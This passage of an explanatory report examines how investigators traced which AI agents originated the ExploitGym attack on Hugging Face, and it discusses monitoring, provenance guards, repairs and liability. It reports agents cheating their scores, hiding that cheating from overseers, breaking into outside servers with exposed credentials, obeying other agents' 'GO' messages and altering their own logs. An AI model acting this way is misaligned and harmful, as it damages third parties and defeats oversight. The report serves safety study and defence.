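The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs, each on its own isolated machine.

Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages they all used, and began leaving text there for one another. About 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board by the end of 13 July, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

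Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated. Much of the work on the board therefore went into hiding the cheating from a check that OpenAI wasn't running. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find details of the scorer or records of other runs. The paper was innocent, but it contributed to the plan, much as an old memo might in the billing case.

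### Candidates for the originator

The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. PHASEONE10841 posted the first message on the main board at about 23:00 on 8 July (all times are UTC), asking for help with a task it had found impossible. At about 08:00 on 9 July, it came across a Hugging Face dataset that users could open only with the owner's approval, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. Wijk and colleagues think this request started the search for credentials.

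At about 09:40 on 10 July, 38148c found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Its reasoning included "Need immediately report to MARB", so the investigators think an agent called MARB051 had probably given it the job. If so, PHASEONE10841's request had passed through at least one other agent before 38148c acted on it. The quoted line is the only evidence the investigators cite for this link, and they had left OpenAI's offices by the time they added the episode to their report.

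At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent, 38148c, found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private files. CURRENT repeated the method and posted its version to the board. MARB051 then dropped another project, announced the discovery and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The number of agents taking part rose quickly from about 06:00. At about 16:00, JAN183411 managed to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it became one of the main coordinators of the attack.

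| Agent | When | What it did | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | 9 July, about 08:00 | Asked for Hugging Face credentials | Originated the search, as far as the records show |
| 38148c | 10 July, about 09:40 | Found credentials and posted them | Carried out the search |
| 38148c | 11 July, about 04:40 | Found a way to read private files | Originated the break-in |
| CURRENT | 11 July, soon afterwards | Repeated the method and posted it | Relayed it |
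| MARB051 | 11 July, soon afterwards | Announced it and organised others | Relayed it |
| JAN183411 | 11 July, about 16:00 | Ran commands on the servers, then coordinated | Extended the attack |

Who originated the plan depends on which plan the investigator means. PHASEONE10841 is the best candidate for the plan to get into restricted parts of Hugging Face with other people's credentials. For the plan to break into the company's servers, the best candidate is 38148c, since neither report describes an earlier message suggesting it. If so, 38148c received an aim from other agents and chose the method that did the damage, like the billing planner that reworded the memo.

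JAN183411's place in the table is less certain. OpenAI describes an agent that confirmed a technique for running commands but didn't use it, and then an agent that used it soon afterwards. OpenAI names neither, and its report mostly refers to "an agent" or "a workload", so it's hard to tell whether one agent took both steps. JAN183411 may have used a technique that another agent had discovered.

Agents had also shown interest in Hugging Face before PHASEONE10841's request. According to OpenAI, they had tried to fetch material from the site on 8 July and had asked on the board for public files stored there. In May, during training, an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. OpenAI does not link that episode to the July attack, but the model that did most of the attacking had been in training while agents were using improvised message boards. PHASEONE10841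 may therefore have learned to try such things in training. It would still be the originator in this run if nothing it had read gave it the idea.

### A coordinator that did not lead the attack

PHASEONE[big] would be easy to blame. (The brackets mark where OpenAI removed part of the name.) It joined the board on the morning of 9 July with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work to other agents.

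Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 runs that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that came from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

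Most of those assignments were about making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. After the attack had begun, PHASEONE[big] sent some about Hugging Face, in case the site's servers also ran the programs the agents were supposed to exploit. The agents it asked found no connection, and it seems to have stopped pursuing the idea. It helped create the project that gave the attack its purpose, but it did not propose or lead the break-in. An investigator who ranked agents by the number of assignments they sent would still have put it near the top.

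Most of the attackers also seem to have joined without orders. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. Each could have several reasons for joining. The analysis found that only 25 joined at least partly because of a direct assignment or a division of labour, while 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents. Unlike the billing executor, which received an approved plan, most of these agents learned of an opportunity and decided to take it, often after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

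At least one agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack. Another agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, using email credentials from a machine the agents had broken into. An agent signing itself 38148C vetoed the idea because it would mean deceiving a person. This was probably the same 38148c that had originated the break-in, so one agent may have originated one harmful plan and blocked another. A finding about what an agent did at one step is therefore weak evidence of what it did at others.

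### Matching messages to their writers and readers

The board's software kept 1.2 million entries that looked like messages, most of them fragments of files. The investigators reassembled these into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Each entry included whatever name its writer had typed, which was weak evidence of who had posted it, so the investigators also used about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. If a transcript contained the command that posted a message, they knew which agent had written it.

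Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. In each section of a transcript, they picked out the five most important messages the agent under investigation had written and the ten most important it had read. A message counted as read only if the agent had done something with it. Matching the two lists showed the investigators which agents had influenced which others.

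The AI agents also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the message changed what its reader did. The investigators squared the scores and added them up, so a 5 counted for 25 and a 2 for 4. These scores measure influence rather than origination, so CURRENT's version of the break-in could score higher than 38148c's if it was easier to follow, even though the idea was not CURRENT's. The scores are also a model's judgement of what would have happened without the message, as in the methods that use logs of failed runs.

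The choice of transcripts made a large difference. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They traced 15 messages about the attack and found the writers of only 3. A more thorough search by OpenAI found the writers of 6, and a check of about 300 messages found the writers of a quarter. Because so many writers were missing, the earliest agent in the collection to mention a plan could easily have been passing it on from another agent.

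OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some of the earlier ones. These changed the investigators' understanding of the case. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a phase of some large project.

To check the larger collection, they drew 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, identified the likely writer of 6 more, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board. That wording is slightly stronger than this check alone supports, because 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 95% to 99.8%.

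Some transcripts also had gaps or ended early, which left the investigators with a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. That is plenty for describing the attack as a whole, but it may not be enough to identify an originator, which can depend on a single message. The chance that an idea first appeared in a gap would be nearly 10% if the gaps were random, but it was higher for some ideas than for others because many gaps were at the ends of transcripts or just before a machine was reset.

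### Putting the steps in order

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the steps between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its machine for the date. If an agent saw the time *T*<sub>0</sub> and then, *n* steps later, the time *T*<sub>1</sub>, they estimated the time of the *k*-th step in between as

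*T<sub>k</sub>* = *T*<sub>0</sub> + (*k*/*n*)(*T*<sub>1</sub> − *T*<sub>0</sub>).

The formula assumes that every step took equally long. If an agent saw the time at 04:00 and again ten steps later, at 05:00, and the first step took 50 minutes, the formula would give 04:06 as the end of that step instead of 04:50.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered places where estimating was easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes.

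Timing errors of a few minutes don't affect the order of the main candidates, whose steps were mostly hours apart. They could matter for CURRENT, which followed 38148c closely, but the messages show that CURRENT came second, because it praised 38148c's discovery before repeating it. A reference like this is better evidence of who came first than two estimated times.

### Which model the agents ran on

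About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

These figures might suggest that the research model was far more likely to join an attack. That doesn't follow without knowing how many agents ran on each model, which neither report gives. The ratio of the two models' rates of joining is

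(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (*N*<sub>research</sub> / *N*<sub>Sol</sub>),

where each *N* is the number of agents that could have joined. The first part is 19. If OpenAI had started 19 times as many agents on the research model as on Sol, the two would have been equally likely to take part. If it had started equal numbers, the research model would have been 19 times as likely.

OpenAI has other grounds for holding the research model mainly responsible. Agents running on it found the credentials and carried out the main steps of the break-in, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol mostly repeated techniques or used credentials that others had posted. This comparison also depends partly on how many agents ran on each model, since the model with more agents had more chances to make each discovery first.

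### When two agents have the same idea

The first agent in the logs to have an idea is not always the one that later agents copied. At 21:13 on 9 July, an agent called AIC71C created and announced a personal mailbox on the board, where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, 23619E created its own mailbox and considered in its reasoning whether to introduce this as a new convention. Mailboxes then appeared elsewhere on the board, and the investigators found an agent that had looked at another agent's mailbox and clearly copied the idea.

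If the originator is whichever agent the idea first appeared with, it was AIC71C, though its mailbox may have had no influence. Wijk and colleagues believe 23619E reinvented the idea. They may be right, but AIC71C's announcement was on the same board, and they don't report checking whether 23619E had read it. If the announcement was in 23619E's input, 23619E was a relay, even if the idea seemed original in its reasoning.

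More than one agent invented the message board. Other agents had started one about five hours before PHASEONE10841's first message, in a different part of the same software and without its knowledge. When replies began to arrive, PHASEONE10841 concluded in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently not realising that its own message had prompted many of them. An investigator who relied on its account would have missed its role in prompting them.

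OpenAI gives an earlier time for the first message, 16:01 on 8 July. OpenAI may have dated the board from PHASEONE10841's first test entry, while the investigators dated it from the first request for help. PHASEONE10841 had been making test entries for about seven hours before it wrote anything for other agents to read, which would put the first test entry at about 16:00.

Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent called c03220 posted a way to compute the flags. Messages on the earlier board contained the same idea, but the investigators could not date them. As a result, nobody can tell whether c03220 brought the idea over from the earlier board, the copying went the other way, or agents on each board came up with it separately.

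Such coincidences are likely when many agents run on the same model and have similar tasks. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 0.5% chance of thinking of asking for Hugging Face credentials by itself. About six of them would do so on average. If an overseer had removed the first, the chance that at least one of the others would still have had the idea is

1 − 0.995<sup>1,199</sup> = 99.8%.

The 0.5% figure is invented, and the calculation treats the agents as independent, although they shared a model and read one another's messages. But the calculation shows how an idea that is rare for any one agent can be almost certain to appear in a large group. PHASEONE10841 could be the originator of the request and still have made almost no difference to whether the attack happened. The same problem arose with the billing reviewer that would have deleted the invoices anyway, except that here there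 were hundreds of possible replacements instead of one.

An event before the attack supports this. Agents had used the package store as a message board in May and June. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI moved to a new copy of the store, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. The new board cannot have depended on messages from the old one, though it could have depended on habits the research model had learned in training.

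### Evidence the investigators lacked

Re-running a step could have shown whether 38148c would have looked for credentials without being asked. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. An accurate replay would also have needed copies of the board and of Hugging Face's servers as they were at the time.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model made ordinary mistakes, once leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a chart and another time reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's analysis did not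 make clear that this was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. Findings about the main candidates' steps are among the safer ones, because the report quotes specific messages or reasoning for most of those steps. Findings that depend on sorting thousands of transcripts, such as those about the agents' motives, are harder for a person to check.

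The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had altered the record of their own tool calls, all apparently in small and obvious tests. But OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

For most of the attack, any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began signing their messages. By the end of the day, 19 had posted public keys, and together they had signed 429 messages, or about 0.7% of the total. The first key appeared at 07:33 that day, two days after the break-in began, so none of the messages that identify the candidates were signed. The investigators therefore relied on the transcripts, which showed that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

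A signature on this board could show only that two messages came from the same key holder, because nobody had verified who first claimed each name. Some agents checked signatures carefully, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

Wijk and colleagues mostly describe what particular agents did and why. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* focuses more on why the company's models behaved this way at all. OpenAI writes that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

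OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. The agents' discussions on the board are evidence for the role of impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some of that difference may be due to time. Agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The figures alone can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of having longer to search for a way around it.

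OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for getting round restrictions, and that this kind of probing became more common over part of the training. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behaviour began in legitimate training, where agents worked together through an official tool, and spread to situations without one.

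After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its public products. This suggests that the set-up of the original evaluation contributed a great deal to the attack. But OpenAI doesn't say in its report which model it tested, and it changed the instructions and software together, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

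The two reports differ on some facts and on the agents' motives. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write that 38148c found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14 in what appears to be the same discovery. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In the analysis of 100 agents, almost all had both motives. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

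People at OpenAI also had chances to stop the activity. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance at the time. An investigator who looks only for the first agent to suggest attacking Hugging Face would miss this decision.

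The explanation based on training would matter most for preventing another attack, since it would apply to every agent running on the research model. Outsiders have also checked it least, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a scope that excluded the origins of the behaviour in training.

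## What each kind of evidence allows a monitor to do

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face, eight days after the break-in. In late August, outside investigators reported which agents had started the attack. Their account came too late to limit the attack, though it could help prevent another.

Provenance labels let a monitor intervene earliest. Software attaches them as text moves through the pipeline, so a guard on the delete tool can check a label and refuse the call before anything is deleted. A monitor that reads logs is always at least one step behind the agents. It can raise an alarm during a run that lasts for hours, but it may be too late to stop the billing executor, which deletes the invoices seconds after the reviewer approves the plan. Replay is mostly useful for investigating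 afterwards, because it needs a recorded run. The masked re-runs used against prompt injection are an exception, since they repeat a single step before allowing its tool call.

The earliest evidence is also the least informative. A label gives the source of a text or a permission, a log shows what each agent read and wrote, and a replay can test whether a step made any difference.

### Checking where a permission came from

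*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared a guard that checked the origin of a permission with one that saw only its latest state. In the experiment, a planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. It can use Alpha's own specialist, which earns it between 2 and 10 points, or one at another organisation, Beta, which always earns it 10. The file may go to Beta only with approval, which reduces the payoff to 9, or after sanitisation that the file's own rules allow.

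A quarter of the scenarios let the agent make an ordinary change to a file, such as relabelling it, after which the file's permission would read "allowed" even though the original restriction still applied. Abdullah X calls this laundering. The local guard checked only the file's current permission. The provenance guard checked the original restriction and any approval or sanitisation that had legitimately changed it.

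Three other conditions had written instructions and no guard. The "constitutional" prompt explained that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not remove its restrictions, and the "provenance" prompt added the original permission. In the last condition, the agent had no guard and no information about the restriction. Four models each played 96 scenarios under every condition.

| Condition | Runs with a violation, out of 384 | Runs completed without one |
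|---|---|---|
| No rule and no guard | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short prompt | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Constitutional prompt | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Provenance prompt | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Local guard | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Provenance guard | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

Under the provenance guard, agents tried something forbidden in 51 runs, and the guard blocked every attempt. A blocked agent could choose another action, and in 44 of the 51 runs (86%) it then finished the task properly. Under the local guard, agents tried something forbidden in 46 runs. The guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 of them, but in 8 of those 32 the agent later committed a violation. The other 14 runs ended in a violation without any block.

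The local guard's recovery rate was 22 out of 32, or 69%. Eight runs ended in a violation, and 22 of the other 24 finished properly, so the lower rate doesn't mean that its agents were worse at finding another route.

The local guard failed in 22 of the 96 laundering runs and in no others. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the failures and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. In a further test on the hardest cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more expensive model, got a violation past the local guard in 25% of runs. Abdullah X deliberately built this weakness into the local guard, so these figures show how often models use such a gap when it exists, not how common it is in real systems.

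In the holding-folder case, the billing department has the same gap if its delete tool accepts anything in a folder labelled "temporary files". A guard that kept each invoice's original restriction would block the deletion. But it would do so no matter who had thought of the deletion, because it traces only the permission.

The experiment provides little evidence about relays, because only the planning agent made decisions and a run ended as soon as that agent handed the file to a capable specialist. Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

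A guard may still be needed even with good instructions, despite the constitutional prompt's perfect score. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that a leading model with its policy in its instructions still let forbidden calls run in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke them, and refused about 9% of harmless requests. A separate guard cut successful violations by 40% to 44% compared with relying on the agent, and refused fewer harmless requests. Instructions and guards also leave different evidence. The constitutional prompt produced no forbidden attempts, while the provenance guard produced a list of 51 runs for an investigator to examine.

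### Labels that are wrong, old or missing

A guard that enforces labels is reliable only if the labels are correct. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a guard that blocked all 45 forbidden actions in a test and allowed all 45 permitted ones. The paper explains that any correct implementation of its rule would get this score by construction. The guard checks labels and permissions but not content, so if the billing reader's software labelled a customer's email "staff request", the guard would treat the email as a staff request.

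Permissions also change during a run. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents that worked from a saved copy of the policy took an action that the current policy forbade in half of 240 trials. When they reread the policy before acting, they took only one forbidden action. A further check prevented that one too by rejecting any proposal not tied to the current version of the policy. But it accepted only 83 of the 120 actions that the policy required, so the department would lose 37 required actions to stop one forbidden one. That might be worthwhile for deletion, but probably isn't for sending a reminder.

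A missing label is harder to handle. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines systems that store facts for agents and sometimes withdraw those facts. Filters worked when the store marked a fact as withdrawn. When withdrawn information arrived indirectly and unmarked, it got past the filter in 5 of 810 trials on one configuration of a store called mem0 and in 24 of 810 on another. On Zep, a store whose interface doesn't support such a filter, it got through in 364 of 810. A separate guard that judged the text itself stopped all the mem0 failures but only reduced Zep's to 315, and it sometimes withheld facts that were still valid.

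### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Astra, a newer model that might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, must be monitored whenever it uses tools.

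In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the tool calls, the reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

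OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from late October, describes four automatic layers followed by a human response. The layers are detectors, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the software running the model then refuses the job's next request. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet.

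The human part of the response takes much longer than the 35 seconds. According to OpenAI, a Hugging Face server exposed its internal settings at 04:38 on 11 July, and agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board by 05:04. If the alert and decision had taken the full hour, they would have come too late to prevent the posting, but might have come before most of the attackers joined. An earlier alarm would have helped more, and the agents had already prepared the file they used by 03:12.

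OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had already used its investigation of the breach to improve how well the monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how soon they would notice a new kind of attack.

Stopping a job requires only its ID, not the name of the originator. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every evaluation or agent of a given type. It also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason for escalation. A monitor that examined each run separately could miss a plan that formed across several of them.

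The question of who originated a plan also arises when a company investigates an incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety documentation that includes such investigations before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A finding about where a plan began could therefore affect whether a model's training goes ahead.

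### Choosing the repair

If an agent originated the plan, the department can rewrite its instructions, replace its model, or ask the AI company to retrain that model. If the agent relayed the plan, the department can require it to check what it passes on. If the plan came from outside, the department can restrict the source. The table shows how each repair would apply to the four versions of the billing case.

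| Repair | Planner invented it | Document contained it | Reviewer added it | Harmless parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the planner's instructions or replace its model | Removes the cause | Leaves the document in place | No effect | Might help |
| Give the reviewer a duty to look for deletions | Likely to stop it | Likely to stop it | Unreliable, since the reviewer is the source | Works if the reviewer considers both lines together |
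| Keep instructions in documents out of the summary | No effect | Removes the cause | No effect | No effect |
| Require a person's consent for each deletion | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it, if the person sees what is in the folder |

OpenAI made all three kinds of repair after July. For originators, it is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping. For relays, it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also cut off or restricted the internet access and shared services that the agents had used to find credentials and exchange messages. Because OpenAI made these changes together, a year without a similar attack would not show which had worked.

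Repairing the wrong agent leaves the fault in place and alters a component that may have been working. Chen and colleagues' best method that only reads traces identifies the right agent in about 66 of 100 failed runs, so a department that acted on every answer would make about 34 repairs to the wrong component. The method finds the exact step in only about 30 runs, so in roughly 36 others the department would repair the right agent for the wrong decision. Getting the step wrong matters a great deal for an orchestrator that acts fifty times, but little for the billing planner, which acts once.

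Re-running the pipeline after a repair, before relying on it, can catch wrong repairs. Suppose each fault causes harm in 24% of re-runs, as in the billing case, and a repair to the wrong component changes nothing. Five re-runs would all end harmlessly with probability 0.76<sup>5</sup>, or 25%, so about 9 of the 34 wrong repairs would still look successful. With 20 re-runs the probability falls to 0.4%, and the department would probably catch all 34. The test is much weaker for rare faults: if a fault causes harm in 1% of runs, 20 re-runs would all end harmlessly 82% of the time even though nothing was fixed.

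A clean result also doesn't prove that the repair fixed the originator, since a stricter reviewer would stop the planner's deletions too. Stopping the deletions may be enough for the department's immediate purposes. When the attribution is doubtful, it makes sense to start with a repair that works wherever the plan came from and to put off replacing a model until replay supports it. Here, that repair is requiring consent before deletion.

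### Watching the relays

A relay can make a plan look authorized as well as pass it on. *silence is endorsement* (2026) describes this happening when an agent passes on a claim of permission but drops the note that nobody has verified it. Suppose a customer writes to the billing department, "someone in your office told me you would delete these invoices", and the agent reading the message summarizes it as "the office has agreed to delete these invoices". The proposed action hasn't changed, but it now appears to have the office's approval.

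The researchers kept the action and the claim fixed and removed only the wording that marked the claim as unverified. Approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. These are small models, but two hosted models showed similarly large shifts. In a full pipeline, where one agent proposed an action, another summarised it and a memory stored it, three different monitors approved between 57% and 81% of risky actions. Summarisers often weakened the warning that the claim was unverified, and the programs that compress memories often removed it.

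During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission, reasoned "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. A monitor that checked where the permission came from would have found that the sender had no authority to give it.

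These cases are a good reason to watch relays as closely as originators. But the billing deletion passes through several agents, and a monitor that judged the content at every handoff would have to reread the plan and raise the same alarm each time. It could instead judge the content where a plan first appears and again before the executor acts. At the relays, it could check whether anything has been dropped, such as a source label, a condition or the word "unverified". The software can do part of this more reliably by storing the verification status in a separate field that no agent can rewrite.

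If a relay never objects, that is evidence about that agent, and possibly about every other agent on the same model, but what it shows depends on which plans the relay received. A reviewer that approved a hundred harmless plans did its job. To learn whether it would object to a harmful plan, the department could occasionally send it one as a test, with the executor disconnected. If the reviewer approved 60 such plans in a row, its true objection rate would probably be below 6%. The department should also mix in harmless plans, because a reviewer that rejected everything would otherwise pass the test.

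The result can guide the repair. If the reviewer objects once its instructions tell it to look for deletions, the fault was in the instructions. If it still doesn't object, the department needs a different reviewer. OpenAI concluded in its own case that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is treating this as a training problem. Some agents on the board did refuse, so tests can measure how often agents go along.

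### What to record

Four items in the log would let an investigator attempt most of the tracing described so far.

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The full input to each step | To see whether the plan was new at that step |
| The version of the model and of its instructions | To re-run the step, and to find other agents that may do the same |
| The sender of each message, recorded by the software | To follow the plan back without relying on names that agents type themselves |
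| The parent task | To connect a step to the request or agent that started it |

The parent task is the easiest kind of evidence to overlook. When many agents work at once, the message just before a step in the log may be unrelated to it, so a monitor can use the parent task to help trace where the step came from. Staff can also use it to identify which other jobs to stop when they halt one.

For steps that can do damage, the department should also record permissions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a decision log that records the item an agent used, the context, how much influence the item was allowed, the reason, and the authority withheld from it. An entry for the old memo might read "may inform the summary but not authorise a deletion". If the invoices were deleted anyway, the investigator would know which rule had failed.

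Storage is cheap for short runs. Abdullah X's 5,280 runs used about 8.9 million tokens in 10,720 calls to the models. At four characters per token, that is roughly 36 megabytes of text. Long runs take more, because each step's input usually repeats everything before it. If every step adds *m* tokens, storing the full inputs of *n* steps takes

*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *m* *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, this is about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes. Storing each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces each step received, takes about 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes plus the lists. Reading the records is likely to cost far more than keeping them, if OpenAI's figure of 20% is any guide.

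Privacy is the greater difficulty. The department could store the text of the inputs separately from the rest of the record and delete it sooner, while keeping the senders, versions and parent tasks for years. After the text is deleted, an investigator could still tell which agent sent a message to which, but not whether the message already contained the plan. Apart from any legal duty to keep logs, the department would want to keep the text at least until customers can no longer dispute the related invoices.

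## Who answers for the harm

Customers can't sue the planner over the deleted invoices. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, and an agent has no money to pay damages. Someone else has to answer for the harm, such as the company that wrote the planner's instructions, trained its model, sold it or connected it to the other agents. These may all be different companies. Suppose firm P supplies the billing planner as an online service and firm E supplies the executor. The department still runs the reader, the reviewer and the script that passes text between the agents.

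Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that most law on AI agents assumes a single system with a known developer. If an agent picks other companies' agents during a run, no human has chosen the combination that causes the harm. Responsibility is easier to assign in the billing department, because its script sets in advance which agent comes next.

### From a step to a company

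How much it matters who originated the plan depends on the kind of legal claim. In a contract claim, it hardly matters. If the department promised to look into every dispute and then destroyed the records, it broke that promise no matter which agent had the idea.

To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Knowing where the harmful plan originated helps to show which precaution was missing. If the planner invented the deletion, firm P may have tested the planner badly. If the instruction to delete came from a planted document, perhaps the department should have stopped its reader from passing on instructions.

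Under product liability, a customer has to show only that a defective product caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. In a pipeline, it may be unclear what the product is. Srinivasan points out that the usual rules on component parts assume a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the developer of an orchestrator "assembled" a product from agents it never selected.

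The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In the billing case, firm P can say that the reviewer should have rejected the plan, the department can say that firm P should never have proposed it, and firm E can say that it only did what the department had approved.

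With AI, each company may also try to blame the machine. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper which argues that a system's autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility. California has a similar law, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

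Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses this defence. Read literally, the law takes it away from all of them, but each can still present evidence that another was at fault. Firm P can't argue that the planner acted alone, but it can argue that firm E's executor should have refused.

Chesterman (2026) thinks, in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. The billing deletion looks like a mistake within a delegated task, because the staff asked for matching totals and the department had given the executor the delete tool.

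### Four views of who should answer

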